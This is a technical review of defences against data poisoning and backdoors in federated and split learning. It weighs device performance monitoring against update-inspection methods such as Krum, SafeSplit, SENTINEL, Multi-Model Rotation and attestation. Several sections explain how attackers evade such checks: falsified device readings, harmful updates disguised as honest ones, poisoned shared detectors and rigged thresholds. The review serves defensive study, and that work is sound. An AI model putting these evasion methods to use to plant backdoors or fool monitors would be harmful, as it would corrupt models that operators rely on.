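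Minder has two advantages that a monitor for poisoned data would usually lack. The machines in each job have the same type of graphics processors and network cards, and the training software divides the work evenly among them. Normal readings therefore rise and fall together from second to second. The normal level depends on the job. For example, Deng and colleagues note that 70°C is normal for a graphics processor at a high clock speed but a sign of trouble at a lower one. Minder doesn't need to know the right temperature as long as the other machines are doing the same work.

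The faults also have large effects on device metrics. When a process crashes, the processor load on its machine falls while the other machines continue or wait. A device training on poisoned data runs the same program at nearly the same load.

In a fleet of phones or cameras, the operator would first have to group devices by model and workload, and some groups would be small. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues had only five Raspberry Pi 2s. A common rule is to flag any device more than three standard deviations from its group's average, but no device can exceed that limit in a group of ten or fewer. If nine devices have a processor load of 50 percent and the tenth has a load of 90 percent, the average is 54 and the standard deviation is 12.6, so the tenth device is only 2.85 standard deviations away. A more extreme reading would not change this, because it would increase the standard deviation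 in proportion.

The operator can solve this by comparing each device only with the others in its group, but this assumes that most of the group is healthy. Minder performed poorly when a failing network switch took 32 of 600 machines offline at once, although such cases made up less than 1 percent of faults. If seven of ten devices held poisoned data, as in some of Kuchida's runs, the three clean ones could be the outliers, and if all ten did, there might be no outlier.

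### The dispute over detecting malware

Researchers have argued for more than a decade over a similar method, which detects malware using a processor's hardware performance counters. These counters count events such as memory accesses and wrongly predicted branches, and record far more detail than a reading of processor load. *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection*, an early paper by Demme and colleagues, found that data from the counters could identify malware on Android and Linux, including new variants of known families.

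Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested the claim in their paper's title, *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, by running 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs 32 times each on ordinary Windows computers. Many earlier studies had used virtual machines, in which the counters give different values. Kuchida's experiments avoid that particular weakness because they ran on physical boards.

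Zhou and colleagues then divided the recordings into training and test sets in two ways. The first division was random, so recordings of the same program could end up in both sets. The second kept all the recordings of a program together, so the classifier had never encountered the test programs. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either of them is low:

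| Classifier | Same programs in both sets | New programs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| AdaBoost (a combination of simple classifiers) | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% |

The neural network's recall fell from 75 to 22 percent on new programs, so it had mostly learned to recognise programs from its training data. The random forest lost only 3.5 points, which suggests it had found some differences that carry over to new programs. Kuchida's classifiers could likewise do slightly or much worse on devices and sessions outside their training data.

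Even the random forest's errors would be a serious problem on a real computer. Half the programs in the test were malicious, and on new programs the forest had a precision of 84.4 percent and a recall of 78.4 percent. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 14.5 percent. At that rate, the forest would wrongly flag about 190 of the 1,323 executable files on a clean Windows 7 installation. Zhou and colleagues give 264, but they multiplied the number of files by the share of alarms that are false (20 percent) instead of by the false-positive rate.

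Zhou and colleagues also combined Notepad++, a harmless text editor, with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. None of their classifiers detected the combination, even after training on both parts separately. They argue that counters cannot reveal a program's purpose. Ransomware and legitimate encryption software perform the same kind of calculation and differ in who holds the key. This objection is stronger for poisoned data, which add no instructions of their own.

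The counters are also less reliable than many studies assumed. Das, Werner and colleagues explain in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* that interrupts, other programs and the operating system's scheduling can change the counts, so two identical runs may give different values. They warn that a variation of 1 to 5 percent can spoil a detector that relies on small differences. Only four of the 41 security papers they reviewed acknowledged the problem, and none tried to correct for it.

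According to a follow-up by Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2021), many researchers have since avoided the weaknesses the group identified. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 percent accuracy for a neural network that uses 16 counters. The study evaluated its classifiers on 3,700 harmless and 3,700 malicious entries, although the original data had nearly twice as many harmless entries as malicious ones. On most computers, malware makes up a much smaller share of programs. If one program in 100 were malicious and the classifier were right 82 percent of the time on both malicious and harmless programs, only about 4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

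Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested a related use of the counters, detecting programs that spy on others through the processor's shared memory cache. They built a detector like those in earlier papers and got similarly good results. But when they hid an attack inside a harmless program, the counter values showed no statistically significant change. They concluded that the method was not ready for real-world use.

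## Watching devices compared with inspecting models

Most defences against poisoning examine what a device sends. Mislabelled pictures barely change the amount of work a device does, but they change the weights it returns, so an update should give more direct evidence of poisoning than a chip's temperature. Kuchida argues for monitoring the hardware partly because many inspection methods need heavy computation and technical expertise, which are scarce where small devices operate. Some methods do have these requirements, but others clearly do not.

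### Distances between updates

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, is the ancestor of many later methods. It assumes that honest updates lie close together. If n devices send updates and at most f of them are poisoned, Krum gives device i the score

score(i) = Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖², over the n − f − 2 updates w_j closest to w_i

where ‖w_i − w_j‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two devices' weights. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

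In the invented example below, the model has a single weight and one of the five devices may be poisoned, so each score covers the two closest updates:

| Device | Weight | Two closest weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.05 |
| D | 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| E | 5.0 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 28.90 |

Krum picks B's weight of 1.0. An ordinary average of all five would have been 1.86, because E pulls it up.

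Krum's guarantee holds only if n is greater than 2f + 2, where n is the number of devices and f is the number of poisoned ones. With ten devices, that allows at most three poisoned ones, so the guarantee would cover only those of Kuchida's poisoned runs that had one poisoned device.

Krum can also ignore honest devices with unusual data, such as the camera beside the bottle bank, because their updates are far from the others. But an attacker can add a penalty during training that keeps a harmful update close to the honest ones.

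### Test data and learned detectors

The server can also run each returned model on test pictures. A model trained on many flipped labels might do noticeably worse than the others. The test pictures must resemble the devices' own, and the server may not have any that do. In client-side evaluation, the server instead sends each model to other devices, which test it on their pictures and report the results. However, poisoned devices can report false results, and every device receives models from which it might reconstruct another device's data.

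Testing a model on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal a backdoor. To find one, the server can try to reverse-engineer the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any picture to that class. If a tiny patch is enough for one class while the others need large changes, the model probably has a backdoor.

A learned detector replaces these fixed rules with a model of what normal updates look like. One common design is a small network that compresses each update into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. After training on clean updates, the network rebuilds familiar ones accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly, so a large error is a sign that an update may be abnormal. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied anomaly detection to both poisoned data and manipulated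 updates. Like Kuchida's baseline, such a detector needs examples known to be clean.

### Split learning: SafeSplit

In split learning, the server has no complete models to compare. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the devices also take turns, each starting from the model the previous device left. Two honest devices with identical data would therefore finish with different models, and one poisoned device passes the damage on to every device after it.

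Their system uses the U-shaped variant, so the server holds only the middle layers, called the backbone, and inspects those. After each device's turn, it takes these steps:

1. It stores the new backbone along with those from earlier turns, keeping the last N, where N is the number of devices.
2. It calculates how each turn changed the weights and converts the change into frequencies, using the same transform as JPEG compression. It keeps only the low frequencies, because those change most when a model has to learn something that contradicts its earlier training.
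3. It adds up the distances from each change to its N/2 + 1 nearest neighbours, much as Krum does.
4. It separately measures how the direction of the backbone's weights has shifted.
5. It accepts a backbone only if both scores are among the N/2 + 1 lowest. If the newest backbone fails, the next device starts from the most recent one that passed.

Rieger and colleagues tested SafeSplit mainly with ten devices, two of them malicious. One backdoor made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. It worked 59.3 percent of the time without a defence and never with SafeSplit, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 66.6 to 62.7 percent. Across five image collections, no backdoor worked more than 3.4 percent of the time with SafeSplit. Krum, adapted to split learning, failed to stop the backdoor in the same kind of system.

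SafeSplit was also tested against attacks that swap the labels of two classes, which is closer to Kuchida's label flipping. It reduced the attacks' success rate from 22.7 to 3.8 percent on average, compared with 3.4 percent for an unattacked model.

The acceptance rule wrongly rejects many honest devices. With ten stored backbones, at most six can pass, so at least four fail even if nobody is attacking. This does little harm because the server only skips the rejected work and lets the device take part again later. After 50 rounds without an attack, accuracy was 66.6 percent with SafeSplit and 69.3 percent without it. An operator who permanently expelled devices on the same evidence would soon have few left.

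SafeSplit would need changes to work on Kuchida's test bench, where the devices trained in parallel. But a simpler check was available there, because the server already calculated the loss on each device's pictures. A device whose loss stayed well above the others' might have wrong labels, and comparing ten losses takes almost no computation.

### Pipelined training: SENTINEL

Pipelined training spreads a large model over many machines, each of which runs a few layers and passes its activations to the next. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted "verifier" machines between these stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations that pass through it:

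m_new = β × m_old + (1 − β) × h

Here h is the average of the newly arrived activations, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the running average changes. The verifier measures the distance between each machine's activations and the running average in four ways, and does the same for the gradients coming back.

The thresholds come from recent normal distances. If their median is 1.0 and the middle half lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the conventional rule flags anything at least 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 above or below the median. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1 percent. It bans a machine immediately for an extreme deviation, and otherwise only after five violations. A run of 100 clean steps cancels one violation.

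Dolatabadi and colleagues trained language models with up to 4 billion weights on as many as 176 machines. They report F1 scores consistently above 90 percent. The most damaging attacks were the easiest to detect, and weaker ones sometimes went undetected.

SENTINEL doesn't address poisoned data, however. It considers attackers who replace or distort activations, and it assumes that honest machines run the first layers, where the training data come in. If those data were mislabelled, every later machine could process them correctly and the verifiers would have no tampering to find.

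### Comparing several models

Some methods judge a device by its past updates. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, argue that these histories are too short when devices take part irregularly. Suppose poisoning shifts a device's updates by an amount b, and honest updates typically vary by σ. To detect 80 percent of poisoned devices with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the server needs about

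7.8 × (σ / b)²

observations of each device. If the shift is as large as the normal variation, that means eight. If it is half as large, it means 32. When each device has a 20 percent chance of taking part in a round, 97 percent of devices will have provided fewer than eight updates after 20 rounds.

Infrequent participation also slows the collection of device readings. At that level of participation, recording Kuchida's baseline of ten clean rounds would take about 50 rounds of shared training. A device could record the baseline sooner by training alone, but waiting for repeated alarms would still be slow.

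Behfar and Mortier's alternative, Multi-Model Rotation, trains several copies of the model at once. In every round, a different random group of devices trains each copy, and the groups may overlap. The server then compares the copies' weights and their losses on a shared set of test inputs. If one copy drifts from the rest, the server flags the devices that trained it as suspect.

If honest and poisoned updates vary equally around their own averages, the expected squared distance between two copies after one round is

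(2η² / n) × [p(1 − p)b² + V]

where η is the step size, n is the number of updates per copy, p is the share of devices that are poisoned, and V is the natural variation between updates. Suppose b² is four times V. Poisoning 10 percent of the devices then raises the expected distance by 36 percent, while poisoning 1 percent of them raises it by only 4 percent, which would be easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. If all the devices are poisoned in the same way, p(1 − p) is zero and the copies reveal nothing.

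Behfar and Mortier simulated 100 devices on one workstation. Each device trained a small language model on short sentence openings, and the malicious ones added trigger phrases. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a method gives a poisoned case a higher score than a clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 20 percent of devices available, Multi-Model Rotation had an AUC between about 0.75 and 0.9 against backdoors, while Flanders, a method that relies on past updates, fell to about 0.55.

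These results don't show that irregular participation was the cause. If irregular participation were the cause, Flanders should have done much better with half the devices available, but it reached only 0.55 to 0.6. The comparison may have put Flanders at a disadvantage because Behfar and Mortier used their own version, which reduced each update to 128 numbers and filled in missing rounds by repeating a device's latest update.

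Multi-Model Rotation also performed poorly against attacks that push the model slightly in the same direction every round. Its AUC against these was 0.3 to 0.45, worse than guessing. In another test, with three copies of the model and five malicious devices among the 100, it did not isolate a copy in any of the three backdoor runs. Behfar and Mortier report that it usually raises an alarm almost at once, but they give no false-positive rate. Speed alone doesn't show that it can detect attacks, because a detector that raised an alarm in every round would be just as quick.

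### The cost of inspection

Krum takes very little computation at the scale of Kuchida's experiments. Ten devices form 45 pairs, and comparing 2 million weights for each pair takes 90 million squared differences. Each difference takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition, so the total is 270 million operations, compared with the 200 million that Kuchida's network uses to classify one picture.

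Other kinds of inspection require far more computation. The following estimates are for one federated round with ten devices, assuming 1,000 test pictures per model and, for each of the six classes, a trigger search of 1,000 steps with 32 pictures per step.

| Task | Billions of operations |
|---|---|
| Comparing all updates with Krum | 0.27 |
| Running every model on the test pictures | 2,000 |
| Training on all ten devices | 7,500 |
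| Searching every model for triggers | 1,150,000 |

Krum adds less than 0.01% to the computation of the round, while the trigger search multiplies it by about 150. Kuchida's objection is therefore reasonable for the search but not for Krum. Both run on the server, so the limited power of a Raspberry Pi is not an obstacle. Kuchida's server, a laptop, already received every device's weights to average them.

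The computation Krum requires grows with the square of the number of devices. A thousand devices form 499,500 pairs, so comparing their updates to a model with 100 million weights would take about 50 trillion squared differences, or 150 trillion operations. A server performing 10 trillion operations per second could do this in 15 seconds. Memory may be the greater difficulty, because the updates would occupy 400 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. If the server first reduced each update to 128 numbers, as Behfar and Mortier did for Flanders, it would need only 64 million squared differences, fewer than for Kuchida's ten devices. But the reduction might discard the evidence of poisoning.

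In tests with 5 to 30 devices, SafeSplit's running time grew in proportion to the number of devices. SENTINEL's verifiers do work proportional to the number of activations, which ordinary processors can handle. Dolatabadi and colleagues contrast this with checking the machines' calculations by repeating them, which would take up half the machines.

Behfar and Mortier report that Multi-Model Rotation used less time and memory than training with no defence. This is hard to believe, since the server has to store and compare several models instead of one. The difference probably comes from how they ran or measured the tests, so it is weak evidence of how much time and memory the method needs.

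### The cost of monitoring

Kuchida calls device monitoring lightweight and planned to use the feasibility study to check that it added no significant overhead. The study's results cover temperature and training time but not the load from the monitor, and the later experiments don't appear to measure that load either.

Performance readings would add little to the data a device sends. If a monitor recorded ten metrics once a second at 16 bytes per reading, a five-minute round would produce 48 kilobytes, less than 1 percent of the 8 megabytes in an update with 2 million weights. If the device calculated its own CPI, it could send a single number instead.

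Calibration takes much more computation. Ten rounds of clean training on ten devices take about 75 trillion operations, enough to run Krum on the same devices for more than 270,000 rounds. The operator can keep the resulting model, but none of the devices can be used during the hour of idle readings. Each recalibration repeats both the training and the idle hour.

False alarms also mean that someone has to check each flagged device or do without its data. Monitoring Kuchida's ten devices would therefore probably require more resources than comparing their updates.

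### No comparison on the same training runs

No published study appears to have tested device monitoring and update inspection on the same training runs. Kuchida's three experiments don't include an inspection method, although the server had all the updates. Running Krum on those updates would have shown whether it picked out the same poisoned devices as the monitoring did.

Accuracy figures from separate studies can't settle the question. If scores follow bell-shaped curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 to 0.9 means a detector can classify 68 to 82 percent of each group correctly. Kuchida's random forest reached 81 percent accuracy in split learning, which is within that range, but it may have used shortcuts. The two studies also used different models, data and attacks.

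Kuchida's own measurements give some evidence that updates show poisoning more clearly than device metrics do. In the last three layers, the difference between clean and poisoned gradients followed the level of poisoning more closely than the DCPI did for any of the four corruptions. However, a server can't measure this difference directly during real training, because it doesn't know what the device would have sent if its data had been clean.

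### When encryption hides the updates

In a simple version of secure aggregation, each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If two devices have updates of 3 and 5 and their random number is 40, the server receives 43 and −35. It can add these to get the correct total of 8, but it can't infer anything about either device's update from that device's number alone.

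Krum cannot work on these numbers, because the distances between them are random. Multi-Model Rotation could in principle still compare its copies, since it needs only the combined update from each group. But Behfar and Mortier's procedure for finding the responsible devices uses individual updates, so the server might be able to identify only the suspect group.

Monitoring has an advantage here because device readings travel separately and remain visible. But if the server excludes the second device after the first has sent 43, the 40 no longer cancels and the total is wrong, unless the system can recover the missing number. The server should therefore check the readings before the devices disguise their updates, which is possible because Kuchida's score is ready by then.

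Secure aggregation makes a device monitor more useful, but it also makes the monitor's mistakes harder to correct. Most alarms may be false, and the operator would have no individual updates with which to check them.

### Monitoring first, inspection second

An operator could combine the two methods by using device readings to decide which models to inspect. In the earlier example with 1,000 devices, the operator would inspect about 196 models, including eight of the ten poisoned ones, but would miss the other two.

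If the inspection method detects 90 percent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean ones, the possible designs compare as follows:

| Design | Models inspected | Poisoned devices caught | Clean devices flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every model | 1,000 | 9.0 | 19.8 | 31% |
| Monitor first, then inspect | 196 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 66% |
| Inspect 196 models at random | 196 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 31% |

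Monitoring first avoids four fifths of the inspections and most of the false alarms, but misses about two more devices. This would be worthwhile for a trigger search, which takes a lot of computation for every model. It makes less sense with Krum, because the server can compare all 1,000 updates in seconds. A quick comparison of updates could also replace monitoring as the first stage.

The gain in precision assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated. A camera in fog might have both unusual readings and an unusual update. If the monitor also flagged every clean device that inspection would wrongly flag, there would still be 19.8 false alarms, and precision would be only 27 percent.

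The design also depends on the monitor working on devices it has not encountered before, and Kuchida did not test this. If its alarms on such devices were no better than chance, the operator would get the result in the last row while believing the monitor had found the most suspicious devices.

### Access, cost and blind spots

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Evidence | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
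| Device monitoring | Reliable readings and a clean baseline | Little data to send, but long calibration and many false alarms | Kuchida: 77–81% accuracy on ten devices with the DCPI alone, possibly helped by shortcuts | Poisoning that leaves the device's workload unchanged |
| Krum | Every device's update | Tiny for ten devices, but grows with the square of their number | Rieger and colleagues: failed to stop a backdoor after adaptation to split learning | Harmful updates close to honest ones; poisoning of many devices |
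| SafeSplit | The server's own layers after each device's turn | Grows in proportion to the number of devices; discards some honest work | Rieger and colleagues: backdoors worked at most 3.4% of the time on five image collections | Poisoning of half the devices or more |
| SENTINEL | All activations and gradients passing between machines | Trusted verifiers and an honest warm-up period | Dolatabadi and colleagues: F1 above 90% with up to 176 machines | Poisoned training data; weak tampering |
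| Multi-Model Rotation | Several models, plus individual updates to trace a device | Storing and comparing the extra models | Behfar and Mortier: AUC of about 0.75–0.9 against backdoors in one simulation | Slow, steady attacks; the same poisoning on every device |

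## Attackers the method cannot see

Kuchida assumes an attacker who fully controls a device's training data but cannot interfere with the monitoring. The attacker has no access to the model, its updates or the training settings, and leaves the software unchanged. Kuchida calls this threat model minimal but realistic.

This assumption is realistic for an outsider, such as somebody who smears the lens of another person's drone, but not for a participant who attacks deliberately. In federated learning, a device's owner can read the model and can usually change the software, including the monitor.

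A device monitor can catch an attacker only if the attack changes how the device runs and the operator receives honest readings. Both depend on what the attacker controls:

| The attacker controls | Should the readings change? | Can the operator believe them? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene in front of the sensor | Barely, if at all | Yes | Ino and colleagues poisoned a detector this way but reported no device readings |
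| The stored data | Perhaps, if the files differ | Yes, unless the attacker can also change the software | Kuchida found higher scores on average, possibly because of file handling |
| The training program | Only if the change adds or removes much work | Only if the attacker cannot reach the monitor | Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues caught six kinds of data-falsifying software and missed two |
| The whole device | It makes no difference | No | Untested for the DCPI |

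Attackers at the top of the table do not falsify the readings, but their attacks may leave no trace in them. Those at the bottom can replace the readings with any values they choose. The method is most likely to detect attackers between these extremes, who make the device do extra work during training but cannot alter the monitor.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the DCPI against an attacker who knows about it. Kuchida corrupted the pictures with ordinary image tools and did not try to hide the effects from the detector.

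### The scene in front of the sensor

The sound attack by Ino and colleagues, which altered no software, exploited the way their fault detector learns. The detector consists of several small networks, each of which learns one normal pattern of vibration. It compares every new measurement with all of these patterns and raises an alarm only if none is a good match. During setup, it adds a network whenever the vibration differs enough from what it has already learned, so a machine with two operating modes gets two networks.

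The false vibration led the detector to add a network for an operating mode that did not exist. That network later matched the real fault, so the detector raised no alarm.

A device monitor might have detected the extra work of training another network. But the device would do the same work if the machine really had a second mode, so the operator could not tell an attack from a real second mode. The experiment cannot show whether the device's performance readings changed, because a PC did the calculations and the device next to the fan only collected the measurements.

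There is no direct test for cameras either. Kuchida's blurred and partly covered pictures imitate a dirty or blocked lens, but they were made by editing image files. A better test would place two identical cameras side by side, cover one lens with a translucent film, and train a device on the pictures from each. Any difference in the readings would then come from what the cameras captured, not from the editing program.

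### The stored data

An attacker who edits the stored data can finish before training begins, so the main trace left is a change in how long the files take to load. Flipping labels does not change even the loading time, and it produced the weakest trend in Kuchida's scores.

An operator could monitor the device all day to catch the editing itself, but this would also record everything else the device does. It would still miss an attacker who relabelled the pictures on another computer before copying them to the device.

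### The training program

An attacker who can change the training program can manipulate the update directly, without corrupting any data. In Kuchida's setup, each device performs roughly 750 billion operations per federated round. Multiplying all 2 million weights in the finished update by a constant increases that total by only 0.0003 percent, too little for any measurement of processor load to detect.

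A device that skipped training and sent invented weights would be much easier to notice, because an operator who looked at its processor load would see at once that it was nearly idle. Kuchida's threshold rule could still miss it. With an idle CPI of 0.01 and a clean CPI of 0.05, the threshold is 0.04. A device that stayed idle would have a DCPI of |0.01 − 0.04| = 0.03, which is below the threshold.

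Whether the operator can trust the readings depends on the attacker's access. Telegraf, the monitor in Kuchida's experiments, is an ordinary program that runs on the same operating system as the training. An attacker who can change only the training program may be unable to change Telegraf, but one with administrator rights can change both.

### The whole device

In Kuchida's algorithm, each device calculates its own DCPI, which the operator then checks. The device's owner controls both the operating system that supplies the readings and the program that turns them into a score, and can therefore report any score. More detailed monitoring would not help, because the owner could falsify those readings too.

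An attacker can falsify a device's performance readings without changing the harmful update it sends. Inspecting updates avoids this weakness because the server inspects the same update that enters the model, although an attacker may still disguise a harmful one.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that nobody can tamper with the monitor on a company's own sealed cameras, but not on volunteers' phones. Kuchida proposes the method for temporary networks of whatever devices are nearby, including phones and laptops. The operator doesn't know the owners of these devices, so the assumption is especially hard to justify there.

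### Baselines recorded on poisoned data

Even accurate readings are misleading if the operator compares them with a bad baseline. Kuchida knew which data were clean when recording the baselines. An operator in the field usually cannot look at the data, and may record a baseline from bad data if, for example, a lens is already dirty on the first day.

Suppose that a device has an idle CPI of 0.01 and a clean CPI of 0.05, and that poisoned data raise its CPI to 0.09. These are invented figures. The threshold rule flags the device above twice the difference between the two baselines:

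| Data during the "clean" baseline | Recorded baseline | Flagged above | Result with poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05 | 0.08 | Flagged |
| Poisoned | 0.09 | 0.16 | Not flagged |

The bad baseline hides the existing poisoning and also lets more go undetected. A rule that flags any departure of more than 0.03 from the baseline, up or down, would instead pass the device while its lens was dirty and flag it when somebody cleaned the lens, because its CPI would fall from 0.09 to 0.05.

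Updating the baseline regularly does not solve the problem. If a lens gets a little dirtier every week, each new baseline includes the latest change.

The operator could instead take the baseline from a trusted device with data known to be clean, but only if the hardware is similar. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues tried a comparable approach on their spectrum sensors. A detector trained on some Raspberry Pi models accepted 96 to 99 percent of normal windows from Pi 4s outside its training data, as long as that data included another Pi 4. A detector trained only on Pi 4s rejected every normal window from a Pi 3.

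### Detectors trained by untrusted devices

Devices could also train the detector together, which would give it more examples of normal behaviour than any single device has. But joint training exposes the detector to the same attack it is supposed to find. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues tested this with up to 33 percent of participants malicious.

Their main detector was a network that learned to rebuild normal device readings and flagged any that it rebuilt poorly. It started with 12 participants, whose data came from three physical boards. The malicious participants trained it on readings recorded during attacks, as if those were normal. Another group tried to cancel out the honest participants' work. If K is the number of participants and f of them are malicious, each malicious one sends the last shared model multiplied by α, chosen so that

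(K − f) + α × f = 0

With 12 honest and six malicious participants, α is −2. If the honest models have changed little since the last round, the average is close to zero and the detector loses nearly everything it learned.

The researchers compared plain averaging with several alternatives, including the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle of the participants' values for each weight. A few extreme values therefore have little influence. For the values 1.0, 1.1 and 50, the median is 1.1 and the average is 17.4.

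| Attack on the detector | Plain averaging | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| Passing off attack readings as normal | F1 below 70% on every device with one malicious participant in 12; detector useless with four | F1 above 60% on every device with up to two in 12 |
| Cancelling the model and reporting false thresholds | Withstood only one malicious participant | Still performed very well with six in 18 |

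The median did better still when the malicious participants were Pi 3s, and the F1 score stayed above 80 percent even with four of them.

The false thresholds exposed a separate weakness. Each participant proposed a threshold for how poorly the network could rebuild a reading before the reading counted as abnormal. The server discarded any proposal more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average and used the highest of the rest. Suppose 12 honest participants propose about 1, and two malicious ones propose 200 million and 900 million. The largest value raises the average and the standard deviation so much that the server discards only that one. It then adopts 200 million, and the detector no longer flags anything. Since the median runs went well with six malicious participants, the server may have used the median for the thresholds too.

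No single remedy worked for every detector. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled examples of normal behaviour and attacks, while malicious participants swapped the labels. Plain averaging worked fairly well because other participants had correctly labelled examples of the same behaviour. The median performed poorly, especially on the Pi 3s. The Pi 3s were a minority, so the middle value tended to come from a Pi 4.

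Kuchida's classifiers were not exposed to this danger because one person labelled all the examples, but a version that learned from devices in the field would be. The spectrum-sensor results show that a shared detector based on device metrics can fail in this way, though nobody appears to have tested this with the DCPI.

### Proving which software ran

Attestation gives the server cryptographic evidence that a device ran the expected software. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, extend it to training with a system called SLAPP. It relies on TrustZone-M, a feature of many small ARM processors that keeps a protected area separate from the ordinary software. The protected code uses hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that change if anything in the original changes. One proof takes five steps:

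1. The server sends a signed request that names the function to run and its inputs, such as the current weights. The request also carries a number higher than any before it, so nobody can reuse an old request.
2. The protected code checks the request and blocks interruptions. It then computes a hash of the device's entire program memory together with the request.
3. The function runs in the ordinary area. Before it uses stored data, the protected code compares the data's hash with the one it saved last time. If the function changes the data, the protected code saves a new hash.
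4. The protected code adds the result to the hash from step 2 and signs the whole with a key that ordinary software cannot read.
5. The server checks the signature against the program it expected the device to run.

In federated learning, the device first proves that its dataset is empty. For each measurement, it then proves that the expected program read the sensor and stored the value. Finally, it proves that the expected training program used those data and the server's weights. The server receives the update and the proof but never the data. An attacker who has taken over the ordinary software can refuse to take part but cannot pass off edited data or a manipulated update as genuine.

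SLAPP detected all four attacks that Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tested on a smart meter that adds noise to its measurements for privacy. The attacks altered the program that sets up the stored data, the measuring program, the stored data, or the final result.

The cost depends on the cryptography. On a small board running at 110 megahertz, one proof for a simple sensor function took 0.67 seconds with a shared secret key, about 1 second with ordinary public-key signatures, and about 20 seconds with signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The next table gives the times for a small forecasting model, with a shared key:

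| Step | Total time | Time spent on the function itself |
|---|---|---|
| Take and store one measurement | 0.68 s | 0.008 s |
| Train on 120 measurements, five passes | 3.76 s | 3.07 s |

Nearly all the extra time is spent hashing the program memory. Collecting 120 hourly measurements takes only about 82 seconds of processing over five days. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes put the overhead below 1 percent, but they compare SLAPP with a design that runs everything in the protected area and also produces proofs. The proof adds about 22 percent to the running time of the training function alone, a share that would shrink with longer training.

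These figures do not apply to Kuchida's test bench. The board has 256 kilobytes of working memory, while the weights of Kuchida's network alone take up about 8 megabytes. A Raspberry Pi 4 has a different kind of ARM processor and runs a full operating system, so the server would have to store the expected state of far more software and update it after every upgrade. Blocking interruptions during several minutes of training would also be impractical, although the researchers describe a way to relax that requirement.

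### What a valid proof leaves open

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes say that their approach separates poisoned from authentic data without error. This holds only if "authentic" means the value came from the sensor through the expected program. In the attack by Ino and colleagues, the accelerometer itself produced the false values and the device read and stored them, so every proof would be valid. SLAPP's threat model covers compromised software and networks, and leaves physical attacks on the hardware to other defences.

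Labels entered by people raise a similar difficulty. Attestation could show that the device stored a label as entered, but not that the label was correct. Waste sorting depends on such labels, because someone has to identify a bottle as glass, whereas a forecasting model does not need them because its forecasts can be checked against the next measurement.

An operator could also use attestation to protect the monitor, so that a device's owner could no longer falsify its readings. But if the operator can already verify the training program and the stored data, the monitor adds little. The remaining attackers tamper with the scene or supply wrong labels, and these are the attackers that device readings are least likely to reveal. Comparing measurements from several sensors observing the same scene would be a more direct check.

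### Readings from outside the device

Separate equipment can also provide trustworthy readings. In the feasibility study, Kuchida used the thermal camera, whose record no software on the Raspberry Pi could have altered. Kuchida then judged external sensors impractical for real use and switched to the devices' own readings, which are cheaper but easier to falsify.

As a compromise, *Hardware based intrusion detection using thermal side channels* proposes detecting malware with temperature sensors placed on the chip beside the processor but out of the malware's reach. Garg and colleagues suggest attaching their thermal detector to the device as an add-on, or using it for occasional inspections, such as checking a medical implant when the patient visits a doctor. An occasional inspection could find malware that is still running, but it would be much less useful against poisoned data, because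 the device may have finished training on that data weeks earlier.

The server can also get one external measurement without new equipment by timing how long each device takes to return its update. A dishonest device can delay its response, but it cannot send a genuine update before finishing the computation. Network delays make this measurement less precise.

External readings solve only the problem of trust. If mislabelled pictures do not change a chip's temperature, even an accurate thermal camera will record no change. Someone standing next to the device can also tamper with the readings by warming or cooling it.

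### What the readings reveal about users

More detailed monitoring may detect more attacks, but the operator also learns more about the people who use the devices. Kuchida warns that processor load, memory use and running time can reveal what task a device is doing, when its owner is active, and where the system is vulnerable. Garg and colleagues aim to work out the sequence of a device's operations from its heat, and anyone who can do this to find malware can also observe ordinary activity.

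To put different devices' readings on the same scale, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues had every participant send the server the lowest and highest value of each reading. They acknowledge that sharing even these summaries reduces privacy somewhat, and suggest homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, as a possible remedy.

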